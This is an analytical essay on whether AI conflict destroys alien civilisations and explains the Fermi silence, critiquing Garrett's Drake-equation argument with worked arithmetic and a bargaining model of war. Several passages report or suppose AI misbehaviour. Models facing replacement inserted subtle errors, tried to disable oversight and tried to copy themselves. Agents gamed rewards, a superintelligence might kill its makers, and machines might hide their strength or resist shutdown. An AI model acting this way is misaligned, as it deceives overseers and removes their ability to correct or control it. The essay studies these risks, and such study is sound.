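# Whether advanced civilisations are likely destroyed by conflict with their own artificial intelligence

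## What is claimed, and the background it needs

Some astronomers and AI researchers have proposed that technological civilisations tend to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses them, comes into conflict with them and destroys them. Some add that this is why nobody has found another civilisation. Writers often make both proposals together, but the second takes more to explain. It depends on conditions across the whole galaxy as well as on how the inhabitants of each planet interact with their machines, so it also requires astronomy and biology.

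### The question about the sky

At lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, the physicist Enrico Fermi suddenly asked Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York where everybody was. They laughed, and all of them understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones reconstructs the scene in *Where Is Everybody?* from letters that the three surviving men wrote to him in 1984 and 1985. York remembered that Fermi then estimated the probability of an earthlike planet, of life on it and of something like humans, followed by the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled possible reasons why they had not: interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisation might not last long enough. He told Jones to discount these last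 remarks because his memory of them was hazy, but everything discussed here develops from the idea that technological civilisations may be short-lived.

The puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox, but Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to both words in the name. Fermi published nothing on the subject. The argument comes from Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere would have colonised the galaxy, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence, which he thought could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years, so the puzzle has since included why no such machines are here. Gray objects to "paradox" because Hart's reasoning rests on guesses that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists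 would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among their worlds, and that they would stay for millions or billions of years. Radio searches have also been limited. By Gray's count, surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of the 1 to 10 gigahertz window available to telescopes on the ground, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 gigahertz.

A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), holds that under any name this remains the central problem for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. One can accept that and still agree with Gray about the evidence. The fact to be explained is that no sign of another technological civilisation has yet been confirmed, which is a weaker fact than the absence of all other civilisations. For convenience, this lack of confirmed signs can be called "the silence".

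### The Drake equation

York's account of Fermi's estimates reads like a first sketch of a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down eleven years later, as the agenda for a meeting of about a dozen scientists at Green Bank, West Virginia:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, an introduction by the astronomer Seth Shostak, defines the terms as follows.

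- *N* is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose electromagnetic emissions are detectable.
- *R*\* is the number of stars suitable for the development of intelligent life that form each year.
- *f*<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life.
- *f*<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
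- *f*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
- *f*<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of civilisations whose technology produces detectable signs.
- *L* is the average number of years for which they go on producing them.

Drake compared the calculation to working out a university's enrolment, which is the number of students who enter each year multiplied by the number of years each one stays. The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilisations each year, and *L* is the number of years each one stays detectable. The participants at Green Bank guessed that about one appears each year, which makes *N* about equal to *L* in years. Drake's figure of 10,000 civilisations comes from an assumed lifetime of 10,000 years, and a lifetime of 200 years would give 200. Astronomers have since learned a fair amount about how many stars have planets, and something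 about how many of those planets might suit life. The remaining factors are still almost entirely guesswork, and astronomers cannot measure *L* because the only civilisation they know of is ours, which has not ended.

AI enters the Drake equation through *L*, the mean number of years for which a civilisation is detectable. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) puts *L* at 100 to 200 years. A civilisation that replaces its powerful transmitters with buried cables may stop being detectable without dying out, while machines that killed their biological makers and kept the transmitters running would extend the detectable period. Because *L* is a mean, a few long-lived civilisations can raise it far above the typical value. If 99 civilisations in a hundred are detectable for 200 years and the hundredth for a billion, the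 mean is about ten million years.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson restated the puzzle without relying on radio. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine stages from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humans have reached now, and an explosion of colonisation. Hanson does not claim that the list is complete. As far as anyone can tell, nothing around the billion trillion stars in view has reached the last stage, so at least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop nearly all matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation.

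If the hard step is behind humanity, say in the origin of the first cell, then the sky is empty because almost no planet gets as far as Earth has, and the emptiness doesn't suggest that humanity is in danger. If the hard step is ahead, planets may often get as far as Earth has, but something stops nearly all of them soon afterwards. Traces of life on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth would suggest that the early steps are easy, so more of the filter would have to lie in the later ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave *Where Are They?* (2008) the subtitle "Why I Hope the Search for Extraterrestrial Life Finds Nothing". Hanson thinks that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence.

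The suggestion that AI is the Great Filter is almost as old as the term. In September 1996 someone on a mailing list wondered whether the filter might lie ahead, in a future where benevolent AIs fail to contain ruthless ones. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that a filter ahead would leave humanity about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of starting a wave of colonisation.

In his essay, Hanson considers the possibility that only one in a million worlds at humanity's stage escapes nuclear war and ecological disaster. He thinks this unlikely, but says that even then most of the filter would need another explanation. His figure for the filter is 10<sup>20</sup>, so a catastrophe that kills all but one in a million (10<sup>6</sup>) would leave a factor of 10<sup>14</sup> unexplained. Hanson argues that any explanation based on how societies behave must hold very reliably to account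 for a substantial part of the filter.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI destroys civilisations may mean three things. The majority claim is that conflict with advanced AI destroys more than half of the civilisations that build it. The near-universal claim is that it destroys almost all of them, leaving too few survivors to be noticed. The silence claim is that this destruction explains why nobody has seen an alien civilisation.

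Suppose that 10,000 civilisations in the Milky Way have built advanced AI. The majority claim is true if AI destroyed at least 5,001 of them, but that could leave as many as 4,999 able to transmit, build and travel. A death rate of 99% would still leave 100 civilisations, and the rate would have to reach 99.99% to leave only one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in general in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*: if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves, that would do little to resolve the paradox. The near-universal claim therefore entails the majority claim, but evidence for the majority claim may fall far short of supporting the near-universal one.

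The silence claim requires still more. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the Great Filter and applies them to biotechnology. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must eventually discover the technology, and the discovery must lead "almost universally to existential disaster". The near-universal claim covers only the second condition. If many civilisations never build advanced AI, and they last, they should be visible. There must also have been many civilisations for AI to destroy. If life is so rare that the Milky Way has produced only humans, that rarity would explain the silence even if AI were always fatal to those who build it. Finally, whatever the conflict leaves behind must be hard to see.

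None of this settles how much danger any one civilisation is in. Humanity could face a grave risk from its own AI even if most civilisations in the galaxy survived theirs, or if there were no others. A high average death rate also would not determine the odds for a civilisation that took unusual care.

### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the full argument has five steps.

1. Civilisations arise, and they build AI that can act without them.
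2. The makers and their machines come into conflict.
3. The makers lose, or both sides do.
4. This happens almost everywhere.
5. Nothing visible remains.

The majority claim requires only the first three steps, provided that more than half the civilisations that build such AI both come into conflict with it and lose. The near-universal claim also requires the fourth step, and the silence claim requires the fifth. Writers do not always argue for every step. Garrett, for example, assumes the first.

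A chain of this kind is weaker than any of its links. Give each step a probability of 0.8, where that figure means the chance that the step holds *if all the steps before it hold*. The probability that the whole chain holds is the product:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, the probability that all of them hold falls to 0.64 after two steps, about 0.51 after three, about 0.41 after four and about 0.33 after five. Someone who finds every step this likely should still put the odds at about two to one against the conclusion. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 0.87.

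The figure of 0.8 is a placeholder, and the calculation is easy to abuse. One can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. The safeguard is to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the machines in the second step are a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every intellectual task. Once a conflict with it has begun, the makers' defeat may be much more likely than it would seem on its own, in which case the third step should get a probability closer to 1.

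The figure 0.8 could mean two things. In the sum above, it measures confidence that a step in an argument is true. It could instead be a frequency, the share of civilisations to which something happens. Suppose 80% of the civilisations that build advanced AI come into conflict with it, and 80% of those lose. Then 64% perish, which makes the majority claim true, but 3,600 of the imaginary 10,000 survive. For only one to survive, about 99.995% would have to come into conflict with their AI, and about 99.995% of those would have to lose. Someone may be quite confident that AI is dangerous in general and have no grounds for believing that the frequencies are that high.

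### What is left when the makers lose

The fifth step is hard to reconcile with the third. If the makers lose to their machines, the planet still has inhabitants, and these can use advanced technology and do not need air. Garrett himself notes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to exploring space. Hanson counts machine intelligences among the likely colonists, so an AI that kills its makers and then spreads between the stars has passed through his filter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would not send out at least quiet probes.

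The silence claim therefore needs an account of what happens to the machines. They might be destroyed along with their makers. Garrett describes how AI in weapons systems could help set off a nuclear war that destroys both. The machines might instead survive but do nothing detectable from Earth. Or they might defeat their makers, continue for a while and then destroy themselves. How likely that is depends on how they deal with one another.

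Machines that defeated their makers might form a singleton or a machine society. A singleton is a single decision-making agency with no rival able to challenge it. By definition it could not face a war between rivals, but it could still break down or decide to stay at home. A machine society is a population of artificial agents that deal with one another and have no makers left to answer to. Its survival would depend on social order, a lasting state in which members mostly keep the rules and settle their disputes without destroying one another. A machine society that lost this order could collapse, meaning that it lost its institutions and complexity, but some machines might remain and rebuild. A temporary collapse is therefore not enough for the silence claim. Survivors also matter among machines as they do among makers, because if 10,000 machine societies had come into being, one that kept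 order and spread widely might be enough to end the silence.

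## Garrett's argument that AI ends civilisations before they spread

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, published his argument in *Acta Astronautica* in 2024. He argues that a civilisation that had settled several worlds could survive a disaster on one of them, but he expects AI to become able to destroy its makers long before they have anywhere else to live. Almost every civilisation would then perish within a century or two of becoming detectable, which would leave astronomers with very few to find.

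### Why the makers lose the race

Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI, and then superintelligence, early in their technical history. He expects AI to advance faster than space settlement because progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and AI can help to improve itself. Energy requirements, the limits of materials and the harshness of space constrain space travel, and settlers would also face unsolved medical, logistical and political problems. He cites predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades, possibly centuries.

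Garrett thinks settling other planets matters because separate colonies would be unlikely to die out together. If AI destroyed the population of one planet, the others could learn from the failure, and a remote outpost could test a dangerous system without putting everyone at risk.

Garrett argues that the danger starts before superintelligence. Rival groups within a civilisation are likely to turn AI into weapons to get ahead of one another. AI systems make decisions so quickly that they could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. If militaries rely on them for weapons and real-time defence, this could lead to a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its AI.

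A civilisation that avoids such a war must then deal with a superintelligence. Ordinary AI may need its makers to keep it running, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. It would change faster than anyone could supervise, and its interests would probably not match those of living things. Biological beings use a lot of energy and space, so a superintelligence focused on computational efficiency might see them as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus. He gives no argument that a superintelligence would care about efficiency above everything else.

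Garrett thinks a civilisation is unlikely to save itself by merging with its AI through brain-computer interfaces. A biological body needs complicated upkeep, has limited processing power, declines quickly and is fragile in harsh environments, so he cannot see what a superintelligence would gain from being attached to one.

Regulation might slow the dangerous technology down, but Garrett doubts that it will work. Countries have different priorities, some would be tempted to bend rules they had agreed to, researchers are scattered across the world, and the law would lag behind the technology. He still ends by urging humanity to regulate AI and speed up its settlement of space. That advice makes sense only if a civilisation can change its fate by following it. If humans can, presumably some other civilisations could have too, but his claim about the silence holds only if almost none of them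 did.

Most of these premises concern what could happen, such as AI setting off a nuclear war or a superintelligence killing its makers. Garrett concludes from them that "almost all technical civilisations collapse", which is the near-universal claim, without arguing for how often such events would happen. In a popular article for The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, he asks only whether AI prevents "most life" from producing civilisations that travel in space, which is closer to the majority claim. The premises may well support something of that strength, but explaining the silence depends on the step from "most" to "almost all".

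Distance would protect colonists from a nuclear war or a virus on their home planet, but much less from a hostile superintelligence, because machines travel through space more easily than living things do. If that is the main danger, a civilisation with ten planets may not be much safer than a civilisation with one, and settling other planets before building superintelligence would not save it.

### The calculation

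Garrett reasons that if AI brings disaster before any civilisation can settle other planets, *L* should be about 100 to 200 years, and he puts this figure into the Drake equation. The first three factors, which are astronomical, multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the factors covering life, intelligence and technology he adopts a combined value of 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. So

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

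With these values, a new detectable civilisation appears about once a century, so if each lasts 100 to 200 years, one or two exist at any given time. Humanity is one of them, which leaves at most one other. Garrett adds that radio astronomers would probably miss it, because a large dish covers only a small patch of sky at a time, and stray radio emissions like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from the nearest stars.

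The arithmetic is correct, but Garrett assumes the value of *L*. Nobody has measured it, and he takes it from the scenario that the calculation is supposed to support. In a conference abstract from the same year, *Silent Stars, Awakening Minds*, Garrett (2024) calls 100 to 200 years a "proposed timeframe". The calculation shows that if civilisations die this quickly, astronomers should not expect to have found any. The scenario is therefore compatible with the silence, as are many others.

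Rare life is the obvious one. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values "many orders of magnitude smaller" than 0.1 for the biological and technological factors. To take an invented figure, suppose that these factors multiply to one in ten million. Then civilisations could last for 100 million years on average and *N* would still be one:

$$0.1 \times 10^{-7} \times 10^{8} = 1$$

AI might never have harmed anyone in such a galaxy, and it would look just as quiet.

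Even under optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, our lack of contact with other civilisations does not require lifetimes as short as Garrett's estimate. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use such assumptions to calculate how long civilisations could last without our having been in contact with any. Their limit is about 5,000 years, at least 25 times as long as Garrett's estimate. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction of how long civilisations actually last.

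In Garrett's formula, a lifetime of 5,000 years gives 50 civilisations. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if those 50 were scattered at random, a search of 800 stars (the number Gray counted in targeted radio searches) would have about one chance in 2.5 million of including one. With 10,000 civilisations, the chance would still be less than one in ten thousand. A targeted search is therefore almost as likely to find nothing in a galaxy with thousands of civilisations as in one with two. Surveys of the whole sky cover many more stars but detect only strong signals.

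### What a few survivors do to the average

Because *L* is a mean, Garrett needs more than a short life for the typical civilisation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 99% of civilisations last 150 years and that the remaining 1% last a million. Then

$$L = 0.99 \times 150 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10{,}150 \text{ years}$$

and *N* is about 100 instead of one or two. Nearly all of those 100 would be old. At any moment there would be one or two young civilisations in their brief dangerous period, along with about 100 that had come through it.

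With the other figures unchanged, *L* stays below 200 years only if no more than about one civilisation in 20,000 survives to reach a million years. Garrett's estimate therefore depends on survivors being this rare, and he offers no evidence that they are. The example assumes that survivors remain detectable. If they go quiet after 150 years, their long lives add nothing to *L*, but the missing signals are then due mainly to their silence rather than to the deaths of other civilisations.

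### How lopsided the race would have to be

One can also ask what odds the race with settlement would need to have. As another illustration, suppose that a civilisation has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by AI, and a 0.5% chance each year of founding settlements that make it safe. Whichever happens first decides the matter. Ignoring the very small chance that both happen in the same year, the probability of escape is the yearly chance of escape divided by the sum of the two:

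$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If destruction is twice as likely as escape in any given year, a third of civilisations eventually escape. About 95% have either escaped or been destroyed within 200 years, which fits Garrett's timescale. A short period of danger can therefore leave many survivors.

Garrett could fairly object that the chances are not constant. On his account, AI becomes dangerous long before settlement is possible, so its makers must first survive a period when they cannot escape. The table shows the effect of adding such a delay, and also of a much higher risk. In every case, the yearly chance of escape is 0.5% once escape becomes possible.

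| Yearly chance of destruction | Years before escape is possible | Share that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 12% |
| 1% | 200 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 100 | about 0.0001% |

At a risk of 1% a year, more than one civilisation in 25 would survive even a delay of two centuries, and the delay would have to be nearly 900 years to reduce survivors to one in 20,000. At 10% a year, a delay of one century is more than enough. A race like this can therefore support the claim that nearly all civilisations are destroyed, if the yearly risk is very high and nobody can leave for a long time.

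The risk also has to be very high nearly everywhere. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred is careful enough to cut its risk from 10% a year to 0.1%. After the same century of delay, about three quarters of these careful civilisations escape. If each survivor lasts a million years, these 0.75% of all civilisations raise *L* to about 7,500 years. These numbers are not estimates of the real risk, but they suggest that the outcome depends much more on the differences between civilisations than on the danger facing a typical one. Garrett says very little about those differences.

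### The machines have to fail too

Even if nearly all civilisations that build AI lose a conflict with it, Garrett still has to explain why the machines disappear too, since he says they could spread throughout the galaxy. He also reports that astronomers have found no sign of civilisations spanning many stars or whole galaxies. His conclusion mentions calamities that end both biological and post-biological civilisations.

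Nuclear war is the only such calamity Garrett describes, and he places it before superintelligence, while AI may still depend on its makers. In his other route to disaster, a superintelligence kills its makers with a virus. By his own reasoning, it doesn't need them and has no biology for the virus to attack. Something would have to destroy it afterwards or keep it at home, and Garrett does not say what. He treats the absence of galactic civilisations as a further sign that a filter stops technical civilisations within a few centuries. But this absence can't be the main evidence that the machines fail if their failure is also part of the explanation for it.

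*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which attributes the Fermi paradox to falling populations, has the same difficulty. It considers the objection that machines could take over the missing people's work and continue expanding, and restates the paradox as "Why don't we see machines and AIs colonizing the galaxy?" It suggests that machines never become conscious and so remain tools, citing as evidence that nobody has seen machines colonising the universe. This reasoning is circular. It also assumes that expansion requires consciousness, when a probe would need only the ability to copy itself.

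### A simulation of a "fatal technological singularity"

A computer model might supply the frequencies that Garrett's argument lacks. *Why the silence of aliens could be due to artificial intelligence*, a press account by Adrien, describes a team's simulation of technological civilisations over billions of years. In the scenario that the team calls a "fatal technological singularity", a superintelligence pursuing efficiency consumes all the available energy and other resources, causing biological society to collapse. The critical transition would be visible from Earth, but it lasts at most a few thousand years, so astronomers would rarely catch one in progress. A few civilisations keep control of their AI, live with it in a lasting partnership and become able to colonise the galaxy, perhaps by methods that we would not recognise.

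This is weak evidence. Adrien credits the work to *Acta Astronautica* but gives no title or authors, so a reader cannot trace the study from the article. He also does not report how many civilisations the team simulated, what chance of disaster they assigned to each, or how many survived. These details matter because if the team assumed that most superintelligences would use up their makers' resources, the simulation would produce dead civilisations whether or not real superintelligences behave that way.

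The reported results also fit Garrett's argument less well than they seem to. A transition lasting 3,000 years would give 30 civilisations in his formula, compared with the one or two he finds. And if a few survivors can colonise the galaxy, the main reason we see no civilisations must be that the survivors are invisible to us. Adrien mentions nothing that would stop the victorious AI from expanding once it had used up its own planet's resources.

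Another recent simulation, by Blanco and colleagues (2026), looked at ten possible futures for humanity. According to Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, the team ran each one 200 times, simulating 1,000 years each time, and the outcomes depended on exposure to hazards, pressure on resources and the type of government. For each future they calculated a "duty cycle", the fraction of a civilisation's lifespan during which it has working technology. The results ranged from about 0.38 to 1.00, where 1.00 means that the civilisation never collapsed.

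These numbers also come from a model and are not direct evidence about aliens. They do show that Garrett's argument assumes a collapsed civilisation stays silent for good. If the survivors rebuild, they may start transmitting again, and those later years count towards *L*. A nuclear war would end a civilisation's detectable life within 200 years only if it killed everyone or permanently prevented recovery.

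### Whether astronomers are describing aliens or themselves

Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian of science at the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, has a more basic objection to arguments of this type. Her *Physics Today* article *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024) traces how closely SETI researchers' ideas about extraterrestrials have followed the worries of their own time. She does not mention Garrett, but his argument fits the pattern.

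Her history begins in the Cold War. Drake presented his equation, with *L* as its last term, less than a year before the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1966 Carl Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky asked whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after they become capable of interstellar radio. At a conference in the Soviet Union in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals far from Earth, which would both announce our presence to anyone watching and dispose of the weapons. More recently, as people have worried about the environment, SETI researchers have discussed looking for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of distant planets.

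Shklovsky warned as early as 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings could cause a crisis fatal to a civilisation, and participants in the 1971 conference spent an afternoon discussing AI and whether it might revolutionise or destroy the world. Charbonneau concludes that we know nothing about how technological societies other than our own develop, and that "we project our anxieties about our own civilization onto extraterrestrials".

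An idea can be true even if people came up with it out of fear. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed much of civilisation in 1962, and the scientists who worried about them were right to. Charbonneau's criticism weakens Garrett's argument where Garrett generalises from one civilisation to all of them. He expects the gap between fast AI and slow settlement to recur in every emerging technical civilisation, and he thinks they will probably all badly misjudge what AI will do. Humanity is the only case anyone can examine, and its outcome is still unknown.

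Garrett does not seem to have replied directly to Charbonneau, but a reply can be put together from his paper. Some of his premises rest on physics. Moving living bodies between planets takes a great deal of energy anywhere, while copying a computer program takes very little, so it is reasonable to expect AI to outpace settlement on many worlds. There could be exceptions, such as a species on a low-gravity planet with a second habitable planet nearby. The premises about rival groups, weapons and failed regulation depend on how societies work, and Charbonneau's objection to those is hard to answer. Garrett would probably not mind this, since he says that SETI holds up a mirror to humanity. His argument survives the criticism fairly well as a warning to humans, because it then needs to be right about only one civilisation.

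The objection also applies to optimists. Charbonneau quotes Drake, who hoped in 1992 that an alien civilisation would send us vast libraries of useful knowledge and start a new Renaissance. Drake had no more evidence for wise and generous aliens than Garrett has for extinct ones. If Charbonneau is right, we should not be confident either that civilisations destroy themselves or that they don't.

### What Garrett has said since

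In his conference abstract, Garrett attributes the disaster to AI or "any other fast-evolving technology". This makes a universal filter somewhat easier to believe in, since a civilisation that managed its AI well could still be destroyed by another technology. But AI then explains only part of why we have detected no other civilisations.

The following year he offered a different explanation altogether. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived, and that we miss them because they soon stop using any technology that we can detect. He keeps the same values for the other factors in the Drake equation but replaces *L* with a "detection window", the time that a civilisation's technology takes to grow from just detectable to beyond our ability to recognise. If technology grows exponentially, the length of this window is

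$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

where α is the rate of growth, *K*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level of technology that we could detect and *K*<sub>max</sub> is the highest. He guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between those levels. If technology doubles every 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. Doubling every 25 years shortens it to about 500, and doubling every five years to about 100. For machines that double their technology every year, it is about 20 years. The guess of a millionfold matters little, because the formula uses its logarithm, and even a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> would make each window only two and a half times as long.

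As in Garrett's 2024 paper, a window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations. He suggested then that the others had died, but in the 2025 paper he suggests that they are alive and have moved on to technology we can't detect. Both explanations give the same number, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Garrett calls the new one a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with explanations that rely on rarity or self-destruction.

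He also grants that growth rates probably vary widely across the galaxy, because biology, culture and AI design differ and some societies may deliberately limit AI's development. That is sensible, but it counts against the earlier paper, which required nearly every civilisation to make the same mistake. Automatic beacons are a possible exception to the new explanation, because they might go on transmitting for thousands of years after their builders had lost interest in radio. Garrett concedes that we might expect to have detected some already.

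Garrett still warns humanity about AI. He writes that even if humans fail to control it, a post-biological civilisation might emerge from the failure and continue to evolve and expand without them. He ends by wondering whether human intelligence will still be around when somebody finally makes a discovery.

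## Whether makers and machines would fight

In one of Garrett's scenarios, a superintelligence kills its makers because they use space and energy that it could use for other purposes. For that to happen, the machine and its makers must want different things, and they must settle the matter by violence. Countries, companies and neighbours want different things all the time, but they seldom try to destroy one another.

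### A second intelligent species

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), Mark Bailey, who chairs a department at National Intelligence University in the United States, takes what he calls the second-species argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An advanced AI would in effect be a second intelligent species on the planet, and modern humans have lived alongside one before. They interbred with the Neanderthals, killed some and possibly ate some. Bailey suspects there is room for only one species at the top.

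The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but humans became much more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends mostly on what humans decide.

Both comparisons assume only that the machines' goals differ from their makers' and that the more capable side gets its way. This makes the argument easy to apply to other planets, but it leaves out a lot. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals and lived in the same places, while machines need electricity, metals and somewhere to release heat, so their needs only partly overlap with their makers'. Makers also design machines to be useful to them, which has no parallel in the Neanderthal case. Humans cleared gorillas' forests and hunted them but never fought a war against them. Russell's gorilla comparison is about power, and makers could end up in the same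 position without any fighting.

Bailey proposes AI as the Great Filter partly by eliminating the alternatives. He thinks climate change is too slow, because an intelligent species would have time to respond. He discounts nuclear weapons because they are hard to build and humanity survived the Cold War. But a danger that humans have survived so far could still have destroyed other civilisations. Bailey accepts that astrobiology offers no evidence that AI is the filter. He also wonders whether the first species to build a competitive AI released machines that now travel between the stars and kill any biological beings who reveal themselves. If so, a civilisation that lived peacefully with its own machines could still be destroyed by another's.

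### Goals that favour survival and resources

Bailey uses two theses from Nick Bostrom to argue that machines might try to conquer others even without an evolved urge to do so. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so machines with very different final goals would still pursue them. Stephen Omohundro had already listed several in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), including self-protection, self-improvement, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

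*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. The machine is not hostile to its makers, but it would find no more primes if they switched it off, and fewer if they gave it a different goal. It could find more with their computers and power stations, and it would never have enough primes, because there are infinitely many.

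Much of this argument depends on the machine's goal having no upper limit and no deadline. A machine whose goal is to translate one document and then stop has a reason to keep running for the next few minutes, but hardly any reason to seize a power station. It might conceivably seek extra resources to make success more certain, but the gain would be tiny, and attacking its makers would be a risky way to get it.

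A machine that does want resources doesn't have to take them from its makers. It might trade for them, or mine asteroids that its makers can't reach. Bailey describes many of the shared goals as zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. That is roughly true of power over a single planet, but both sides can survive, and both can use new technology.

The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Makers don't pick a machine's goals at random from the possible ones, so the argument that conflict is likely needs some reason to think that makers who try to build helpful machines will often fail.

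Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, offer evidence that AI systems can learn goals their developers did not intend. Developers do not write goals directly into today's systems. They reward behaviour that looks right during training, and the system may learn something else that earns the same reward. In a boat-racing video game, an AI that earned points for hitting balloons along the course learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another experiment, an AI learned to collect apples, along with shields that protected it from monsters. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

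They also describe two studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that developers meant to replace them with systems that had different goals. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or tried to copy themselves to another server. In one study, the researchers had supplied the goals in the models' instructions. That study is evidence that an AI with a goal may resist losing it, but weaker evidence of which goals an AI would develop by itself.

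Salib and Goldstein think even a partial mismatch in goals is dangerous, because the owners' reaction turns it into a dispute over whether the AI continues to exist. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut the first one down. The AI has a reason to resist, whatever it wants.

The boat and the shields came from current human methods, and another civilisation may build AI differently. The convergence argument doesn't depend on those methods. If ambitious, long-term goals give a machine reason to seek survival and resources here, they should do so on other planets too. Nobody knows whether most civilisations would build machines with such goals.

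### Why opposed interests need not mean war

Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining. People used to explain wars mainly by what somebody wanted. In an interview published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, the political scientist David Lake gives the example of Hitler, whose desire to expand into Eastern Europe would, on that older view, be the cause of the Second World War. On the bargaining view, the two sides must still disagree about something, but most disagreements don't end in war, so a war must have some further cause.

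The standard model comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose that makers and machines disagree about how to divide something worth 1 in total, such as the planet's energy supply. If they fight, the makers have probability *p* of winning all of it. The war costs the makers *a* and the machines *b*, whoever wins. On average, then, fighting is worth

$$p - a \ \text{ to the makers, and } \ (1 - p) - b \ \text{ to the machines.}$$

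Now suppose that they agree to give the makers a share *x*, leaving the machines with 1 − *x*. The makers prefer this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. The machines prefer it if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Every division between those two points is therefore better than fighting for both sides:

$$p - a < x < p + b$$

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war if war would cause any losses. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, humans and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any agreement that gives humans between 40% and 60%.

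The deal may still be unfair. If the makers had only a 10% chance of winning and war cost each side 0.1, the makers' share would fall between 0 and 0.2, so the machines could get nearly everything without a war.

In this model, there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war, so if rational enemies fight, something must have stopped them from reaching it. Fearon considers three possible reasons: private information, stakes that can't be divided, and the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to honour the deal after growing stronger.

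### Hidden strength and indivisible stakes

Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, and the machines know the makers' chance of winning is 0.4. The machines will concede up to 0.5 to avoid a fight. The makers think their chance is 0.7 and will not accept less than 0.6. No offer satisfies both, so they fight, although they could easily have reached a deal if they had agreed about the odds.

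The machines could announce that they are strong, but weak machines would have reason to claim the same. To prove their strength, they might have to reveal the gap in the makers' defences that they planned to exploit. Armies often exaggerate their strength to deter an attack, but machines may prefer to look weak, because looking dangerous gives their makers a reason to switch them off.

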